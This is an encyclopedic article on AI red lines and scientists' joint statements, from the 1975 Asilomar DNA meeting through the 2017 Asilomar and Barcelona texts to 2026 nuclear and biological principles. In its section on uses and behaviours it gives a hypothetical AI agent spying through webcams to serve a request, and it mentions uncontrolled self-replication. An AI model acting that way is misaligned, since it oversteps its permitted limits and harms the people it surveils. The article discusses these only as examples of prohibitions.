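# Scientists' statements on red lines for AI and what they commit signatories to

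## What a red line for AI is and where the idea came from

A red line for AI prohibits a use of AI, or a behaviour of an AI system, whatever the benefit. Since 2017, groups of AI researchers have signed joint statements about dangerous AI, and several of the more recent ones contain red lines. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of such statements, reports that thousands of people and organisations endorsed a set of principles for AI in 2017, and that more than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models.

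Hardly any of these signatures oblige the signer to do anything. A professor who signs a call for a treaty breaks no promise if no treaty follows, and a company scientist can sign the same call and keep working on the systems it concerns. Whether a statement changes anything depends on what others do with it later, above all whether a legislature, a group of states, a funder or a company turns its wording into a rule.

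### Red lines, principles and consensus statements

A red line is a limit that people may not weigh against other aims. One example is that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Chinese and US heads of state agreed in 2024 that this decision must stay with humans. A principle is a general aim that guides choices and that people can weigh against other aims. For example, a developer can accept the principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible and still release a product that puts some people out of work, if it judges that others gain more.

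A consensus statement is a text that a group of experts drafts or approves together and publishes as their shared view. It may contain red lines, principles, both or neither. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research topics, such as how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, rather than prohibitions. A signatory is any person or body whose name appears on such a text, whether or not they helped write it.

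People also confuse red lines with thresholds. A threshold is a measured level of capability or risk that triggers a stated action, such as delaying a release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". This condition lets a company carry on if it believes it has mitigated the risk.

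Even specialists use the terms loosely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts California's Senate Bill 53 as part of a shift towards enforceable red lines. As the paper describes it, the law requires developers to assess the risk of contributing to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk. These duties to measure and disclose risk don't forbid any particular system.

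### Uses and behaviours

A use red line prohibits people from using AI in a certain way, such as for mass surveillance, while a behavioural red line prohibits the AI system itself from doing something, such as copying itself without permission. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council, gives an example of the second kind. An AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even if doing so would help it with a legitimate request. A rule aimed only at users would not cover this case, because the fault lies in the system and the user has not misused it.

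Authorities mostly enforce red lines on how AI is used after the event, by penalising whoever broke the rule. For red lines on how AI systems behave, Russell and his co-authors expect a mixture of penalties and requirements that apply before release, such as licensing or a documented argument that the system is safe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It concludes that the developers of today's large language models probably cannot meet that burden.

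The two kinds of red line overlap more than their definitions suggest. Software cannot hold a legal duty, so every behavioural red line becomes an obligation on whoever builds or releases the system. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments, gives illustrative examples of both kinds. It lists the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure as a behaviour, although it is people who release them. It is more useful for a drafter to ask who would have to act differently if a red line took effect than which kind it is.

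A text is binding if it creates a legal duty that some authority can enforce, regardless of its wording. The European Union's AI Act, which is law, bans public social scoring, the practice of rating citizens by their conduct. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance. Its language is just as categorical, but courts cannot enforce a recommendation. Most scientists' statements have even less standing because no state has adopted them.

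So far the prohibitions that bind are not, for the most part, the ones that the international campaign talks about. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared existing rules with the six fields on which the Global Call's workshops converged:

- mass manipulation
- children's safety
- loss of control
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
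- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons

On a strict reading, the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample falls outside all six. According to the study, this is because the international debate centres on what models can do, and on making developers show before release that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### From arms control to recombinant DNA

Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of a red line to international humanitarian law, arms control and the branch of ethics that deals with absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines all rest on the judgement that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. States made those treaties, but when people who write about AI want an example of scientists trying to limit their own work, they usually cite a meeting of biologists in February 1975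 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. When Michigan Public (2025) reported on the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, one speaker called it a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways.

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make what they called recombinant DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other researchers feared that such work might create new diseases. In June 1973 participants at a conference in New Hampshire voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which then appointed a panel chaired by Berg.

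*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), written for the US Congress, describes the panel's three recommendations. Scientists should postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, should form a committee to write guidelines. And experts should hold an international conference. The panel published its call for a pause in July 1974, and researchers observed the pause. The NIH formed its committee that October, four months before the conference where scientists agreed on the recommendations that the committee would turn into rules.

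About 140 scientists met at Asilomar to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports their conclusion that most of the work could go ahead, provided that the strictness of containment matched the estimated risk. It describes four levels of containment.

- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, and no eating, drinking or smoking.
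- **Low risk:** in addition, no pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols.
- **Moderate risk:** in addition, gloves, negative air pressure, and host organisms with an impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** air locks, a shower at every exit, and the filtering or burning of exhaust air from the cabinets.

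The conference also named experiments that nobody should do yet, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA that contains toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture able to make a harmful product. This was the closest the meeting came to a red line, but in present-day terms it was a threshold. The organisers ruled these experiments out "at this time", with the hosts and facilities then available, so better containment could reopen the question.

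The organisers also could not compel anyone. They urged individual scientists "to use the proposals in this document as a guide" until national bodies had written their own codes. Compliance later became a condition of funding. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (1976) announced guidelines that applied from that day to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies then required the same of the researchers they funded. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes scientists' compliance to a mixture of professional obligation and fear of losing NIH funding.

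No federal statute backed the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, although some states and cities made their own rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines to legislation, partly because he could revise them more easily. He and his successors revised them repeatedly as experiments failed to produce the feared harm. By July 1981 the NIH had exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. Some scientists wanted to make all the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

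Industry was the weak point of the arrangement, though accounts conflict on how private companies, which took no federal grants, were treated. Johnson wrote at the time that the guidelines did not cover them and that most chose to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine, federal agencies used their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories then in the field to comply. Johnson's account fits better with a 1980 bill that would have required organisations outside the guidelines to at least notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on the bill.

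One absolute limit in this history came from the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention, as the work of states, with Asilomar, as the work of individual scientists. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, but decided against adding its own clause because the treaty already banned this.

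### What AI lacks

The most important missing condition is public funding. Companies build the most capable AI models with their own and their investors' money, so no grant-giving agency can do for a statement on AI what the NIH did for the Asilomar recommendations. Looking back in 2008, in a passage that Blue and Hogan quote, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, and warned that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Many of the original organisers had met again in 2000, and the participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited even genetics, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for self-governance.

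The calls for a pause also came at different stages of the technology. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, and the people who called for the pause belonged to the small community that would have to follow it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, convened the 2017 meeting on AI principles at the same conference centre but called for a pause only in 2023, when AI products were already on sale.

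The risk in 1975 was also narrow. An organism might escape from a laboratory, and microbiologists knew how to make laboratories more secure. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can list the possible failures in advance, which makes a scale of four containment levels much harder to write.

Blue and Hogan object that the model itself lets the people who develop a technology decide what counts as a risk and leaves the public to accept the answer. An anniversary essay on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society adds that this approach bred distrust in the long run. Both criticisms have force as accounts of who took part. They fit what followed less well, because the rules got their authority from a public agency, which opened its committee's meetings to the public and from 1978 gave seats to people who were not biologists.

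### Statements on AI since 2017

The AI statements of 2017 consist mostly of principles. A year later the Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts supported, included a firm duty to shut down any system that humans can no longer control.

The phrase "red lines" came up in Brussels, in a group of 52 experts that the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. The final 2019 text contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more," Metzinger (2019) told an audience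 at the European Parliament that March. He and a consumer advocate in the group blamed its industry members, who, counting trade associations, made up half the group. The lobbyist whom the consumer advocate named declined to comment, so the published account comes from the side that lost, but nobody disputes that the words were removed.

Explicit red lines returned in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several in Beijing. They met under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum organises, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) places the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, IDAIS lists it under nearby Oxford, and Noema mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park. Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, names the organiser of the 2026 meeting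 at the Vatican, and Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, describes the meeting's appeal to leaders and the public.

| Date | Statement | Convener | Place | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Pacific Grove, California | AI researchers and developers |
| March 2017 | Barcelona Declaration | Luc Steels and Ramon López de Mántaras | Barcelona | AI practitioners in Europe |
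| March 2023 | Letter calling for a pause | Future of Life Institute | Online | AI laboratories |
| May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | Center for AI Safety | Online | None named |
| October 2023 | Ditchley statement | IDAIS | Ditchley Park, England | Governments and AI developers |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | IDAIS | Beijing | Governments and AI developers |
| September 2024 | Venice statement | IDAIS | Venice | States |
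| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | IDAIS | Shanghai | Governments and AI developers |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | UN General Assembly, New York | Governments |
| July 2026 | Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Vatican | World leaders and the public |
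| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Singapore | Researchers and policymakers |

As the last column shows, the 2017 texts largely addressed the signatories' own profession, so a signatory could in theory be held to what he or she had signed. Since 2023, most of the texts have called on laboratories or governments to act, so a scientist who signs one is usually making a demand of somebody else.

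## Voting on principles at a conference: Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar and asked them to vote on a list of principles for AI. It wanted to find out whether people in the field shared a vision of how AI should develop. The vote produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. None of the 23 is a red line, partly because of how the institute arrived at them.

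### From a long list to a final vote

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure.

1. The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it.
2. They condensed this list into a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying.
3. Before the meeting they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and further principles.
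4. They revised the list substantially in the light of the answers.
5. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the principles. The groups came up with several new ones, improved others, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
6. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and kept only what at least 90% supported.

The conference lasted two and a half days, mostly filled with talks and panels. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, describes a lunch at which each table was supposed to discuss the draft principles and perhaps reword them. The blogger considered most of the principles "generic platitudes". A philosophy professor calmly led the blogger's table through the arguments, but the blogger heard from a friend that other tables "did everything short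 of come to blows". The conference discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so there are few accounts of how a particular wording was adopted or rejected.

The attendee list that Conn published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has just under 160 names, so Blue and Hogan's figure of over 1,000 participants must be a mistake. If everyone on the list voted, 16 objectors were enough to block a principle. The institute's account omits the turnout, the result for each principle, and what the organisers did if two versions of one principle both reached 90%.

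The procedure favoured ideas that nearly everybody already accepted, because the organisers looked for overlap between existing reports and then applied the 90% bar. This appealed to some participants. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that he signed because the institute had carried out "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals instead of adding another list to those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE.

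### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its principles into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The table paraphrases each principle. In the last one, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human.

| Group | No. | Name | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | Research goal | Researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
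| Research | 2 | Research funding | Investors in AI should also fund work on its beneficial use, including in law, economics and ethics |
| Research | 3 | Science-policy link | AI researchers and policymakers should have a constructive exchange |
| Research | 4 | Research culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust one another and be open |
| Research | 5 | Race avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
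| Ethics | 6 | Safety | Systems should be safe throughout their working life, and verifiably so where feasible |
| Ethics | 7 | Failure transparency | If a system causes harm, people should be able to find out why |
| Ethics | 8 | Judicial transparency | A system involved in court decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit |
| Ethics | 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders share moral responsibility for how people use and misuse AI |
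| Ethics | 10 | Value alignment | Highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values |
| Ethics | 11 | Human values | Systems should respect dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| Ethics | 12 | Personal privacy | People should control the data they generate |
| Ethics | 13 | Liberty and privacy | Applying AI to personal data must not unreasonably restrict liberty |
| Ethics | 14 | Shared benefit | AI should benefit as many people as possible |
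| Ethics | 15 | Shared prosperity | All of humanity should share in the wealth that AI creates |
| Ethics | 16 | Human control | Humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions |
| Ethics | 17 | Non-subversion | Those who control highly advanced AI should respect the civic processes that society depends on |
| Ethics | 18 | AI arms race | Nobody should start or join an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
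| Longer term | 19 | Capability caution | People should not assume that AI will stop at some upper limit |
| Longer term | 20 | Importance | People should plan for advanced AI with care that matches how much it could change |
| Longer term | 21 | Risks | Efforts to reduce a risk must match its expected impact |
| Longer term | 22 | Recursive self-improvement | Systems that improve or copy themselves must be under strict control |
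| Longer term | 23 | Common good | Developers should create superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |

Only three of the principles (13, 21 and 22) use "must", and nearly all the others use "should". The single "must not", in principle 13, is qualified by "unreasonably", which lets people weigh liberty against other aims. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) sets out a resolution that would endorse the list as "guiding values", an accurate description.

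### The principles nearest to red lines

Four of the principles deal with matters on which later statements drew red lines, or with the assumptions behind those red lines.

Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Slate Star Codex explains the worry that two teams about equally close to superintelligence will probably both skip safety testing if the first to finish gains a large advantage. The principle makes clear who has to act, but it allows teams to race as fast as they like as long as they keep to safety standards. It doesn't define those standards or specify what a team should do when its rival won't cooperate.

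Lin doubted that there was an AI community that could cooperate. He told Conn that doctors and lawyers have required training, licences and codes of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code can work on AI. According to Slate Star Codex, most participants were also American or European, and they realised that they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, with whom they might have to cooperate to prevent a race.

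The principle on weapons is one sentence: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. A red line would forbid states to build or use such weapons. This principle covers only an arms race, so a state that built them without a rival would comply with it. It also does not specify who should avoid the arms race.

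Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles, but he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that the arms race principle "doesn't seem to have any operational form". A race involves at least two sides, and he expected each to deny that it was racing and blame the other. Another signatory, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, supported the principle, arguing that the first lethal autonomous weapons would be unable to tell combatants from civilians and that despots and terrorists would use them. These are reasons to ban the weapons themselves, which the principle does not do.

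In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the development of their own more capable successors. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. In both subject and tone, it is the closest of the 23 principles to a behavioural red line. Yet its wording implies that people may build such systems, and it does not specify the measures or who decides whether they are strict enough. The word "designed" also leaves out systems that engineers might build for another purpose, such as writing ordinary software, and later use to develop their successors.

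The specialists at Asilomar had not settled whether such systems would ever be dangerous. At a workshop just before the conference, a panel on the subject was subtitled "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", where "takeoff" means a steep rise in AI capability. People could accept a rule about what to do if such systems appeared, however likely they thought that was. It would have been harder to get the required 90% support for an outright ban.

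Principle 19, on capability caution, states that since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This matters for red lines because a ban on developing superintelligence makes little sense to somebody who is sure that superintelligence is impossible. Weld agreed with the wording because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. It still bothered him, because he read it as suggesting that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he thought job losses and terrorists' use of AI were more urgent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who also signed, went further than the text and proposed assuming that AI will become as capable as possible, much as cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

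### What the 90% bar guarantees

The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately. If everyone voted, at most one participant in ten withheld support from any given principle, but it is possible that no one supported the whole list.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people vote on ten principles. Ten people reject the first, a different ten reject the second, and so on, until each voter has rejected one. Every principle passes with exactly 90% support, but nobody accepts all ten. At the same rate, a list of 23 could pass with 230 rejections, an average of more than two per voter.

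The same results could also come from a room with much more agreement. If the same ten of 100 voters rejected every principle, the other 90 would accept the full list. If each voter instead had a 10% chance of rejecting each principle, independently, about nine of the 100 would accept all 23, because 0.9^23 is roughly 0.09. The true figure at Asilomar can't be worked out from the published procedure, but it was probably higher than nine in 100. Some principles may have passed with well over 90%, and objections tend to cluster, since a person who finds talk of superintelligence a distraction is likely to dislike several of the longer-term principles.

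A higher bar would not have helped much. With 23 principles, support for each must exceed 95.7% to guarantee that even one voter accepts them all, and must reach about 97.8% to guarantee that half do. The 90% bar does guarantee that at least 80 voters in 100 accept any given pair of principles, and that at least 50 accept any given five. To measure support for the whole list, organisers would do better to add a final question asking whether each participant accepts all of it.

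The gap matters because the institute then invited people to sign the list as a whole. Weld said he was "a little bit torn" about signing. He had concerns about the wording of many principles and found the list unsatisfying because it did not rank them by importance. He added that many would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides. He signed because he thought the spirit was right and that it was important to move forward. His signature is counted the same as one given without reservations on the institute's counter, which has reached 5,720.

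The Future of Life Institute made such doubts public. Its page *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* linked to interviews with 15 people and invited readers to disagree politely with individual principles. In one interview, *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that the principle on research culture was "a nice ideal" which some organisations and governments might not follow. These interviews are much better evidence of an individual signatory's views than the signature is.

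### Self-regulation, publicity and expertise

Scholars have criticized the method behind the Asilomar principles more than their wording. Blue and Hogan object to the 1975 model and apply the same objection to the Future of Life Institute's conference, which was also by invitation only. They add that the conference promoted longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now, and strengthened AI companies' control over policy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the legacy of 1975 as its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, points out that the researchers who set the 1975 meeting's agenda were the ones its guidelines would govern.

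A sympathetic participant's account is good evidence for the charge of publicity. Slate Star Codex called the 2017 conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research", which some academics had until then pursued in secret. The blogger meant it as praise when he wrote that the conference had convinced everyone that everyone else valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

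Some of Blue and Hogan's other evidence is weaker. They write that much of the conference centred on ways to circumvent regulation and on the inevitability of superintelligent AI. But Conn's published programme includes a session on whether superintelligence is "science or fiction" and another on updating laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. They also count Meredith Whittaker among the absent critical scholars, although her name is on the attendee list. The other five scholars they name, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on it, so their complaint about missing critics is largely right.

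Their reading of individual principles is often sharp. They note, for example, that principle 12 gives people control of the data they generate but not of the data that others collect about them. Hibbard's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) makes a similar objection to principles 7 and 8, which call for explanations after an AI system has caused harm or played a part in a court case. Hibbard considers this much too narrow because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

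Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to organise the conference, defended the process to Gizmodo. He said the organisers had hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while grounding the process in the knowledge of the developers who understand what AI systems can do. He thought the vagueness of "beneficial intelligence" was a strength at that early stage, because it would at least get developers to think about the consequences of their tools. The programme partly reflected the aim of diversity, with speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch as well as from Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

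This answer works better for some principles than for others. Specialists are well placed to judge what a self-improving system might look like and how to contain one, but they have no special knowledge of how a society should share its wealth (principle 15) or protect its civic life (principle 17). Those who work for AI companies also have a financial interest in both questions. Inviting people from more professions does not solve this, because the institute still chose the guests.

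The principles may not even amount to self-regulation. Gizmodo noted at the time that nobody had provided for enforcing or updating them, and that developers could violate them without consequences. Quartz contrasted them with the graded safety rules of 1975. Lin defended the principles by arguing that norms can work without legal penalties, citing the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which he said the United States followed without having signed it. He was less confident when he spoke to Conn, warning that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if norms and principles were the main line of defence.

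### The 2026 principles on nuclear and biological security

Nine years later a different organisation issued a different set of Asilomar principles. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which works on weapons of mass destruction, held a conference at Asilomar on AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The center's announcement, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), counts over 100 expert participants, from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities. In June Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published seven principles:

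1. AI must protect human survival, which includes reinforcing the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate risks, for instance by assessing new capabilities before release.
5. Those who use AI to monitor nuclear and biological activities must do so responsibly, without lowering the standards for evidence or human accountability.
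6. AI governance must include all parts of the world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The wording is firmer than in 2017, with a "must" in every heading. The second principle contains a true red line, since AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons. It also puts the burden of proof on the military to show that new surveillance and nuclear command systems reduce the risk of nuclear use before states deploy them. Other parts are looser than their headings. The seventh principle's heading uses "must not", but its text calls for safeguards and resilience and does not define a breach.

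The participants had no scheduled vote on these principles. The programme, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), listed possible guiding principles as a topic for the first day's breakout groups "if time permits", and as the last of four topics for the closing session. After the meeting, the center announced that the secretariat would soon produce a statement. It came out ten weeks after the conference under five names. In its opening, "We, the Secretariat" adopt the principles on the basis of deliberations among more than 100 experts.

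The organisers answered the charge of self-regulation in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). They argue, much as Aguirre did, that AI companies have to be involved because they usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but add that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. They want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits, and they describe the April meeting as the start of an "Asilomar Process" to develop safeguards. The 2026 principles are explicitly open to revision, unlike those of 2017.

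The two texts record the views of different people. In 2017 about a tenth of the participants could block a principle, so each one adopted is evidence of what the participants thought. In 2026 the secretariat adopted the text itself, and nothing in the published procedure gave the other participants a veto. More than 100 experts took part in the discussions, but nobody has published a count of those who agreed with the result. Herzog and colleagues write that the seven principles "arose from" the conference, although it would be more accurate to attribute them to the secretariat.

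The secretariat was freer to write firm principles because it didn't put them to a vote. It may not have needed this freedom for the nuclear red line, which few people in the field dispute. The lack of a vote matters more for the fourth principle, under which the legal and financial obligations of AI companies should reflect "the overriding priority of preventing extinction risks". OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a speaker at the conference, but the text is not evidence that either company or speaker accepts that principle.

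## Writing a code of conduct in a workshop: Barcelona, 2017

In March 2017, two months after the vote at Asilomar, a group of mostly European AI researchers agreed on a code of conduct for their profession, the Barcelona Declaration. It covers less ground than the Asilomar principles, but its demands are more specific, such as having a public agency certify AI applications before they come into wide use. It contains no red lines, although the invitation to the meeting had raised the subject of autonomous weapons, an obvious candidate for one.

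### Two days at CosmoCaixa

The meeting took place on 7 and 8 March at CosmoCaixa, a science museum in Barcelona. B·Debate and two local research institutes convened it. B·Debate is a programme of scientific debates funded by the "la Caixa" Foundation and the Catalan life-sciences organisation Biocat. The meeting's scientific leaders were Luc Steels, a research professor at the Institute of Evolutionary Biology, and Ramon López de Mántaras, director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA).

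They had planned the declaration before the debate. The *Invitation to B-debate, Barcelona 8 March 2017* (2017), from ODYCCEUS, a research project Steels belonged to, gave the declaration's title and said that this "manifesto" would capture the main result of the debate.

*The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* (Steels and López de Mántaras, 2018) describes the programme. The first day was a small workshop with one session on whether AI was ready for large-scale use and another on its effects on society. The second day was open to the public, with talks on subjects from AI in the cinema to the spread of rumours online. After a closing panel discussion, Steels presented the declaration and most participants signed it.

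It is less clear who wrote the text. Biocat's *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development* credits the assembled experts with drafting it and the two leaders with promoting it. According to B·Debate's synopsis of the meeting, *Inteligencia artificial* (2017), the participants proposed and agreed on it there at the leaders' prompting. The title existed beforehand and public talks filled most of the second day, so Steels and López de Mántaras probably arrived with at least an outline.

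The participants signed the text as a whole, so a signature is better evidence of agreement with all of it than a vote for a single principle at Asilomar was. However, the organisers' accounts leave out which passages people argued over and why some did not sign. The IIIA later put the declaration online, where anyone could sign it or comment.

Geffner (2017), one of the workshop's speakers, showed several of the Asilomar principles on a slide in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good* and asked, "This is all nice, yet how to make this more than just good intentions?" In answer, he blamed free-market ideology for the loss of any notion of the common good and said he thought good AI was impossible without attention to culture and politics. The declaration's answer is narrower and relies on technical standards, a certifying authority and possibly a law on chatbots.

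### Knowledge-based and data-driven AI

The *Barcelona Declaration for the Proper Development and Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, in the version on IIIA-CSIC's website, begins by dividing AI into two kinds.

Developers build knowledge-based AI from the top down. Experts report the concepts and rules they use to solve problems, and programmers turn these into software. A loan program of this kind might contain a rule that rejects anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and the bank could show that rule to a rejected applicant.

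Data-driven AI, or machine learning, works from the bottom up. An algorithm finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data about what people have done and uses them to make predictions. A loan program of this kind might learn from 100,000 past loans. Its decision would then depend on a large set of numbers that the applicant could not interpret and the bank often could barely interpret.

According to the declaration, knowledge-based AI was best at intellectual tasks such as expert problem solving, and data-driven AI at tasks that require intuition, perception or robotic action. Only a combination of the two would realise AI's full potential.

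This division shaped the demands. Engineers had developed ways to verify knowledge-based systems in the 1980s and 1990s but had no equivalent for machine learning, which led to the call for new testing methods. Knowledge-based systems could also show their reasoning, so the demand for explanations applied mainly to machine learning.

The people who wrote the declaration had a professional interest in this analysis. In *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, a Barcelona City Council interview, López de Mántaras said that universities could not match the data and computing power of the technology giants, but still had room to work on reasoning systems and hybrids. The declaration recommends such hybrids and also asks European funders and companies to invest much more in AI and to give laboratories stable funding. Its technical case may still have been right, but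 its writers would have benefited from the money.

### The six headings

| Heading | Main demand | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Spell out what each kind of AI needs in order to work, and take great care to meet those conditions | Researchers and practitioners |
| Reliability | Develop better tests, then have a public authority certify applications before widespread use | Researchers, then European or national agencies |
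| Accountability | Give people an explanation of decisions that affect them, in language they understand, and let them challenge it | Developers and organisations that use AI |
| Responsibility | Make clear whether a message comes from a human or an AI system, and make those behind the system traceable | Legislators and chatbot operators |
| Constrained autonomy | Write clear rules that limit what autonomous systems do, and settle who is responsible for failures | Rule-makers, whom the text does not name, and developers |
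| Human role | Keep teaching, developing and exercising human expertise | Employers and educators |

The case for certification rests on a weakness in how developers test machine learning. They train a system on part of their example data and measure how well it does on the rest. A good score shows that the system can handle more examples of the same sort, but conditions in a hospital or on a road may differ from anything in the data. The signatories therefore wanted proper verification methods first, and then agencies to apply them. They did not ask anyone to hold back applications in the meantime. López de Mántaras was stricter in the interview, arguing that systems such as those that advise on parole should pass something like a vehicle inspection before they reach the market.

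The declaration wrongly states that the European Parliament had "recently decided to create" an agency for robotics and AI that could do the certifying. The Parliament had only recommended that the European Commission set one up, as Steels and López de Mántaras wrote a year later.

The examples given under accountability are decisions on loans, parole, insurance and tax. The signatories wanted people to be able to challenge such decisions "with reasoned arguments", which goes further than receiving an explanation. The organisation making the decision would also need someone to listen who had the authority to change the outcome.

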